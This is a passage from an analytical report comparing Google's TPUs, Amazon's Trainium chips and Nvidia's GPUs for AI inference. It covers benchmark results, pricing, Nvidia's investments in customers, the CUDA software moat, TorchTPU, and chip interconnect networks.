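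Google was also closely involved in the test. It chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimize, and in July it had published a guide to tuning the same model on Ironwood. The optimization took hundreds of engineering hours, and the software was still in private beta. Results for other models could be worse. Ironwood multiplies numbers in blocks of 256 by 256, and models built around smaller blocks leave part of the chip idle. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's gpt-oss could reach at most 25% of the chip's peak rate in one important step.

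An earlier test gave almost the opposite result. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the previous TPU generation performed about five times worse per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that the test used immature software and a list price of $2.70 an hour, far more than large customers pay. Both objections are reasonable, and they show how much these comparisons depend on the price assumed and on who tuned the software.

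### Results for AI agents

Later tests used work closer to what AI companies now sell. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open-source benchmark of the same name for SemiAnalysis. It replays sessions in which AI agents write code over many steps. The median request has about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*), so fast access to earlier parts of the session is especially important.

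Ironwood performed well on four models. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported in November that, with 8-bit arithmetic on GLM-5.2, Ironwood processed 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. It was competitive with the GB300 rack on Kimi K3. It was also competitive on Muse Spark Open, which Meta had designed with GPUs in mind.

The most important change was on Qwen3.5, where Ironwood could now use disaggregated serving. It beat the GB300 rack at every speed when both used 8-bit arithmetic, reversing one of Nvidia's advantages from September. Nvidia's advantage with 4-bit arithmetic also weakened. Nvidia still won on GLM-5.2, but Ironwood at least matched it on Qwen3.5. Nvidia's engineers worked nights and weekends to improve their 4-bit result on Qwen3.5. Shan and colleagues found that the first attempt was still 1.64 times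 worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the range, though they thought Nvidia could eventually regain a slight lead.

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to the AgentX benchmark on November 25. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found that the chip cost less for a given speed than every other chip on the benchmark except Vera Rubin, although it was slower to produce the first token. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives its lead over the GB300 rack as both 4% and up to 2.28 times per dollar, so the size of the lead evidently depends on the setting. The comparison assumed a cost of $1.05 per chip, presumably per hour. Faisal notes that the results, which Amazon submitted itself, are preliminary.

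### Nvidia's newer chips

Cheaper alternatives had not obviously weakened Nvidia's position in inference by mid-2026. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026, DIGITIMES) reported that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference. This is compatible with the test results, because most of them came later and many of Nvidia's fastest-growing customers have no chip of their own. TPUs have also been hard to get. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google couldn't install them as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of power.

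Nvidia's main response has been to raise performance and leave prices high. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, argued in a talk transcribed by Andy730 (*英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*) that cheaper GPUs are a poor way to reduce the cost of tokens. If each generation does 10 to 30 times as much work, he said, the cost per token falls far more than any discount could lower it. He also prefers to measure tokens per megawatt. This measure favors expensive, efficient chips, but it makes sense for a company that can't get more electricity, since its output then depends on how many tokens it can produce per megawatt.

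Vera Rubin seems to be a very large improvement over the GB300. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported Nvidia's own measurements, in which the new rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 and cut the cost per token by a factor of 35. A public benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, later showed a smaller gain. Running Kimi K3 at 50 or more tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin processed 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts and the GB300 processed 2,210 on 60 kilowatts (Nvidia, 2026), so Vera Rubin processed about 11 times as many per kilowatt. The Vera Rubin result was still provisional, and the GB300 was handling only one request per chip, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

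Ironwood only roughly matched the GB300 rack on Kimi K3 in SemiAnalysis's test, so even a fivefold gain would probably put Vera Rubin well ahead of Ironwood. Vera Rubin would have to cost several times as much per hour to lose that advantage.

Ironwood is no longer Google's newest chip, however. Google announced four new TPU systems in 2026 (Vahdat, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, 2026). The inference chip, TPU 8i, supports 4-bit arithmetic directly, and Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. If they are right, Google and Nvidia will keep overtaking each other as they release new chips.

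Nvidia has also added a separate processor for fast responses. The Groq 3 LPU keeps data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the chip. Each chip holds only 500 megabytes and a full rack only 128 gigabytes, according to TrendForce. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, which alone would fill more than three racks at 8 bits each. Nvidia therefore uses Vera Rubin to read the prompt and handle the steps that need a lot of memory, and the Groq racks to generate the tokens.

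The Groq chip is for customers who will pay more for speed. It also gives Nvidia another source of supply, because Samsung, not TSMC, makes it. Nvidia will face competition in this market from Amazon, which in December announced Trainium3SR, its own SRAM-based chip for generating tokens quickly (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

### Investments in customers

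Nvidia has also invested in companies that buy its chips. Patel and colleagues think it does this to keep the leading AI developers as customers without cutting prices, which would lower its gross margin and frighten investors. Nvidia also owns stakes in smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Patel and colleagues argue that this gives those companies a reason to avoid TPUs and AMD's GPUs.

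One claim is that OpenAI saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet without installing any TPUs, because Nvidia feared losing OpenAI's business. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's cost model and seems to treat Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a rebate. If OpenAI buys $100 of chips and Nvidia invests $30 in OpenAI, OpenAI's net cash cost is $70, but it has also given Nvidia shares in return. If another investor would have paid the same price for those shares, OpenAI has saved nothing on its chips. The saving is only what Nvidia paid above that price, plus any benefit from getting the money sooner or more reliably.

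It is also unclear how much TPUs influenced the investment. Nvidia could have had other reasons, such as helping a customer afford more chips. OpenAI plausibly gained bargaining power, but the 30% figure is probably too high.

The threat has since become more credible. In October 2026 OpenAI said it plans to buy Google's TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said Amazon will sell its Trainium3 chips to outside customers in 2027. Xie and colleagues think Nvidia's large markup gives Amazon plenty of room to charge less.

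If these offers force Nvidia to compete on price, its margin could fall before its share of computing does. A chip that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75%. A 30% price cut would reduce that to 64%, still above the 60% that Epoch assumes for Broadcom. The same cut would also lower Nvidia's share of revenue, even if the number of chips sold did not change. In the earlier example, where Nvidia had 60% of compute and 82% of revenue, its revenue share would fall to 76%.

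There is no sign of such a price cut in the 75% margin Nvidia reported in May 2026. But a discount given through investments in customers wouldn't show up in that margin, because Nvidia records the chips at full price and the shares it buys separately.

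## CUDA software and the networks between chips

A cheaper chip saves money only if the buyer's software runs well on it, and programmers write most AI software for Nvidia GPUs first. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is therefore the usual explanation for why customers stay with the company. CUDA probably protects Nvidia's sales to small customers, but it does much less to keep the largest ones, which can afford to write their own software. Nvidia's fast links between chips are a separate advantage, though Google has a strong alternative to them.

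### The layers of CUDA

Most AI developers work in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta began developing in 2016. By one estimate, 85% of AI applications use it (Сизов, 2026, *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*). A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operations on grids of numbers, and the software underneath determines how the chip carries out each operation.

Kernels are the lowest layer of the software. They are small programs that run on the chip itself and perform one operation or a few combined ones. Fast kernels are hard to write because they have to keep the arithmetic units busy while moving data between several kinds of memory, and the best way to do this differs from chip to chip. CUDA lets programmers write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in a language close to C++, and Nvidia supplies libraries of finished kernels for common operations. Compilers generate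 many other kernels.

Serving engines run on top of PyTorch. They process requests from many users in batches and manage the memory that holds each conversation. The two main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, have historically supported CUDA best.

Switching chips takes a lot of work even for developers who use PyTorch and never write CUDA code, because everything below PyTorch changes. The new chip may lack a kernel for some operation or have only a slow one, and the serving engine may lack features it has on GPUs. Problems can also be harder to diagnose. In 2025 Patel and colleagues reported that even advanced TPU users struggled to debug their code, because Google had not published or properly documented its TPU compiler.

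### How a PyTorch model reaches a TPU

Google first tried to run PyTorch on TPUs in 2020 with PyTorch/XLA, which used the XLA compiler to produce TPU programs. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, which makes errors easy to find. PyTorch/XLA instead collected operations into a large graph and compiled them together. Developers had to change their code to mark which parts to compile, then wait a long time for the compiler (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*).

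The next method used JAX, Google's machine learning framework. A tool called TorchAX replaced each PyTorch operation with one or more JAX operations, which XLA then compiled. Developers at vLLM found that translated models ran about as fast as simple rewrites in JAX. But vLLM had to bypass its usual compilation process and repackage the model's weights and stored conversations in a form JAX could track. Patel and colleagues doubted the claim that models needed no changes, because vLLM supported so few models on TPUs.

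TorchTPU, which Google began in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, runs PyTorch code on TPUs without translating it into JAX. It uses PyTorch's extension point for new hardware, so PyTorch treats a TPU much as it treats a GPU. In the simplest case, the developer changes "cuda" to "tpu" in the code. Operations can run immediately, or PyTorch can record them as a graph, which TorchTPU converts to a standard format and passes to XLA. A third mode merges operations as they arrive. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), this mode is 50% to over 100% faster than running operations one at a time.

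Google released TorchTPU as open source on October 20, 2026, as planned. It supported about 450 PyTorch operations at release, and the team had used it to run the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Google says it has tested training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips and reached an MFU of up to 52% with the model Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is well above the 40% that SemiAnalysis assumed for Anthropic. But 52% is Google's best result, on a small model, and Google may not have achieved it on all 8,000 chips.

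Changing one word gets a model running, but not at the chip's best speed. Google Cloud describes the compiler as a strong baseline and relies on custom kernels for peak performance. Programmers write these in Pallas, a language for TPU kernels. Ibarra and colleagues say many Pallas kernels from the JAX route should carry over to TorchTPU with small changes.

A newer language, Helion, is designed to let programmers write a kernel once and run it on different chips. Its TPU version generates Pallas code and tries several strategies to find the fastest. PyTorch's *Helion on TPU* reports that one kernel reached about 79% of the peak speed of one of Ironwood's two main arithmetic units. That is a very good result, though only for one operation.

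Amazon is doing much the same for its Trainium chips. It opened a public beta of its PyTorch software, TorchNeuron, at about the same time as Google's release, EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reported. Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch that makes features less dependent on Nvidia's chips, according to Сизов.

### Which customers CUDA protects

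Larger customers recover the cost of switching chips sooner because moving software to a new chip is mostly a fixed cost. In the September inference test, tokens cost 19% less on Ironwood than on a B200, which costs $1.73 an hour. That saves about $2,900 a year per GPU if the GPUs run all year. If the move takes $1 million of engineers' time, a company with 350 GPUs would earn this back in about a year, and one with 10,000 GPUs in under two weeks. A company with 50 would need seven years, longer than the chips are likely to last.

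Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can afford kernel engineers, and so can the biggest AI labs, which mostly rent their chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 Sequoia interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that OpenAI had long used its own version of PyTorch, and that Anthropic trains mostly on TPUs and runs much of its inference on Trainium and GPUs. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts, and Patel and colleagues thought the weaknesses of TPU software mattered only to "small and/or lazy users."

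However, the 71% figure overstates how much of the market can do without CUDA. Hyperscalers rent out many of their chips, and a small company that rents a GPU from Microsoft depends on CUDA as much as one that owns a GPU. The figure may also have fallen since 2025, because Nvidia's sales to other buyers have grown much faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

CUDA has also helped Nvidia keep at least one very large customer, Meta. Some research teams at Meta used TPUs through PyTorch/XLA from 2020 to 2023, but the software never caught on within the company, and Meta canceled its contracts, according to Patel and colleagues. Meta could certainly have afforded kernel engineers, but the TPUs of that period had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best GPUs, so there was probably less to gain from the effort. When Meta became interested in TPUs again, Google began building native PyTorch support,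 mainly for Meta. In April 2026, *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a joint presentation by Meta and Google, described mixed fleets of GPUs, TPUs and other chips as the new standard.

CUDA therefore seems to be more a fixed cost of leaving Nvidia than a barrier to it. That cost deterred Meta in 2023, but better TPU software and larger savings have since made it easier to justify. This fits the conclusion of a survey by Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that GPUs remain the flexible default while custom chips do best on stable, high-volume work.

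### Models designed around Nvidia's hardware

Dylan Patel thinks the so-called CUDA moat has little to do with CUDA. In the Sequoia interview, he argued that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers of open models choose model dimensions that suit Nvidia's GPUs. DeepSeek, for example, shaped parts of V3 for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and parts of V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chip. A company that builds its product on one of these models has a reason to use Nvidia even if it writes no GPU kernels itself.

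Some models can't reach Ironwood's peak speed in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A model divides attention among many "heads," each of which works with lists of numbers of a fixed length. GPUs multiply in small blocks, so a length of 64 barely reduces their efficiency. Ironwood uses 256-wide blocks, and the compiler fills the empty space with zeros, which take as long to multiply as any other number. Llama 3 8B uses a length of 128, so it can reach at most half of the chip's peak speed in this step. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 64, which limits it to 25%. Basile and colleagues recommend redesigning such models with lengths of 128 or 256, but that is rarely practical for a company that has downloaded a finished model.

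SemiAnalysis's November tests weaken Patel's argument, because Ironwood did well on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese open models of the kind he had in mind. But the tests didn't include DeepSeek's models, which Patel said run badly on TPUs, or gpt-oss. A model that doesn't suit the TPU may mainly take more work to move there. Ibarra and colleagues say a model that suits the TPU takes weeks to tune, while one that doesn't needs new kernels before it can match a GPU.

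The same argument can also favor custom chips. Google designs each generation of Gemini for a particular TPU, and Patel thinks GPUs could be a terrible choice for training Google's or Anthropic's models. He thinks TPUs could be equally bad for OpenAI, whose models activate a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI still plans to buy TPUs, perhaps because it expects to adapt its future models to them or to use them for only some of its work.

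### Can AI write the kernels?

If AI can write good kernels, switching should become cheaper for everyone, including small companies. Patel said in the interview that the software moat had already weakened because models are so good at coding. Google has also released AI agents that help developers move their programs to TPUs and fix any errors that arise.

There is little direct evidence of how much this saves. Patel gave no measurements, and a useful test would compare how long it takes to move the same model with and without AI. The best evidence is the work on Qwen3.5, which took hundreds of engineering hours in 2026, when capable coding models were already available. So AI had not made the job trivial, at least for the first model on a new software stack. But the job wasn't very expensive. At an assumed $300 an hour, even 900 hours would cost $270,000, about a quarter of the $1 million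 in the example above. A small company without Google's expertise would probably need longer.

Nvidia's engineers can use the same AI tools to improve their own kernels. But the tools will probably help Nvidia's rivals more, because Nvidia's advantage comes partly from its large collection of finished kernels, and AI makes such a collection easier to reproduce.

### How NVLink and ICI connect chips

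The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them across many chips, which must exchange partial results many times for each token. A scale-up network is the set of fast links that lets a group of chips work almost as a single chip. Slower networks connect these groups.

Nvidia's scale-up network is NVLink. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, copper cables connect each of the 72 GPUs to a set of switches, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch at full bandwidth. Copper is cheap, but at these speeds it works only over short distances, which is why the group is about the size of a rack.

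Google's ICI (Inter-Chip Interconnect) instead links each TPU directly to six neighbors, two along each of three dimensions. The basic unit is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 TPUs, which fills one rack. The last TPU in each row also connects back to the first, which makes the network a 3D torus. These links shorten the longest routes, because two chips in a ring of N are at most N/2 steps apart.

Data for a distant TPU still has to pass through the TPUs in between. In a group of 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 TPUs, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. A direct link between two neighbors also has only a sixth of a TPU's total bandwidth. Even so, Ibarra and colleagues say small messages often had lower delays on the TPU network than on Nvidia's in their unpublished tests.

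Links inside a cube of 64 TPUs are copper. Links that leave the cube, including those that wrap around to its opposite side, need an optical transceiver to convert electrical signals to light. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 TPUs, so 96 links leave the cube, an average of 1.5 transceivers per TPU. A TPU at a corner has three, and one in the interior has none.

The fibers run to optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to direct light from one fiber to another. These switches save power and time because they keep the light on a path that Google has set, whereas an ordinary network switch converts the light to electricity and reads where each piece of data should go. The full network joins 144 cubes, or 9,216 TPUs. Each cube has 96 external links, which makes 13,824 in total, and each optical switch has 288 ports, so 48 switches are enough.

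Customers seldom use all 9,216 TPUs as one group, because all 144 cubes would have to work at the same time. If each cube worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, that would happen only about 24% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁴). A job that needs 2,048 TPUs requires just 32 cubes, and the optical switches can join any 32 that work, wherever they are in the building, so such a job could nearly always run. As of November 2025, Google offered groups of 4 to 2,048 TPUs, according to Patel and colleagues.

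Comparing 9,216 chips with 72 therefore exaggerates Google's advantage, but groups of thousands are common and give engineers many more ways to divide a model. Small groups matter more for answering a single user quickly than for training, which can spread over thousands of chips. Google's new inference chip, TPU 8i, replaces the torus with a network of switches called Boardfly, which cuts the longest route in a group of about 1,000 chips from 16 steps to about 7. Google's new training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus.

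### The dispute over the cost of optics

Morgan Stanley objects that custom chips need expensive optical links, whereas Nvidia's racks connect 72 GPUs with cheap copper. Patel and colleagues concede that Google's optics cost somewhat more than usual, but they think the savings on switches and ports outweigh this. TrendForce estimated in 2025 that a torus without switches costs less than 20% as much as a network built from layers of switches. Google's saving must be smaller, because it still buys optical switches.

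Morgan Stanley correctly notes that a TPU rack needs optics where an Nvidia rack doesn't, but these probably cost far too little to cancel the TPU's price advantage. A GB200 costs at least $21,000 more than an Ironwood. At 1.5 transceivers per TPU, each transceiver would have to cost at least $14,000 to close the gap, many times the normal price of such parts. Google also needs optical switches, but only one for every 192 TPUs. SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google saves 44% on ownership costs already includes the full torus network. Nvidia's customers also need optics once they connect many racks.

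SemiAnalysis's reply may not apply to other custom chips, or even to Google's future ones. TrendForce expected cloud companies to add switches to their scale-up networks as the groups of chips grew, and reported that Amazon was already doing so with a later version of Trainium2. Google's Boardfly network does the same. These designs give up some of the torus's savings for shorter routes.

### NVLink Fusion

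Nvidia has responded to custom chips partly through NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other companies build the NVLink interface into their own processors. When a customer uses a custom chip, Nvidia loses the sale of a GPU but can still sell the networking equipment around it. TrendForce argues that the program also ties customers more closely to Nvidia's software. The program appeals to customers because they get a proven network without having to design one.

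TrendForce named Fujitsu and Qualcomm as adopters of NVLink in October 2025, and Nvidia had also agreed to connect it to Intel's processors. The chips involved were all general-purpose CPUs, which work alongside Nvidia's GPUs and don't replace them. The more important adopter is Amazon, which said in December 2025 that it was designing its Trainium4 AI chip to work with NVLink. Google has much less reason to adopt NVLink because it has its own network, and Broadcom and AMD are promoting rival standards.

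If custom chips with NVLink become common, Nvidia's share of computing capacity could fall faster than its share of revenue. A rack of Trainium4 chips that used Nvidia's switches would count as Amazon's computing capacity but still bring Nvidia some networking revenue.
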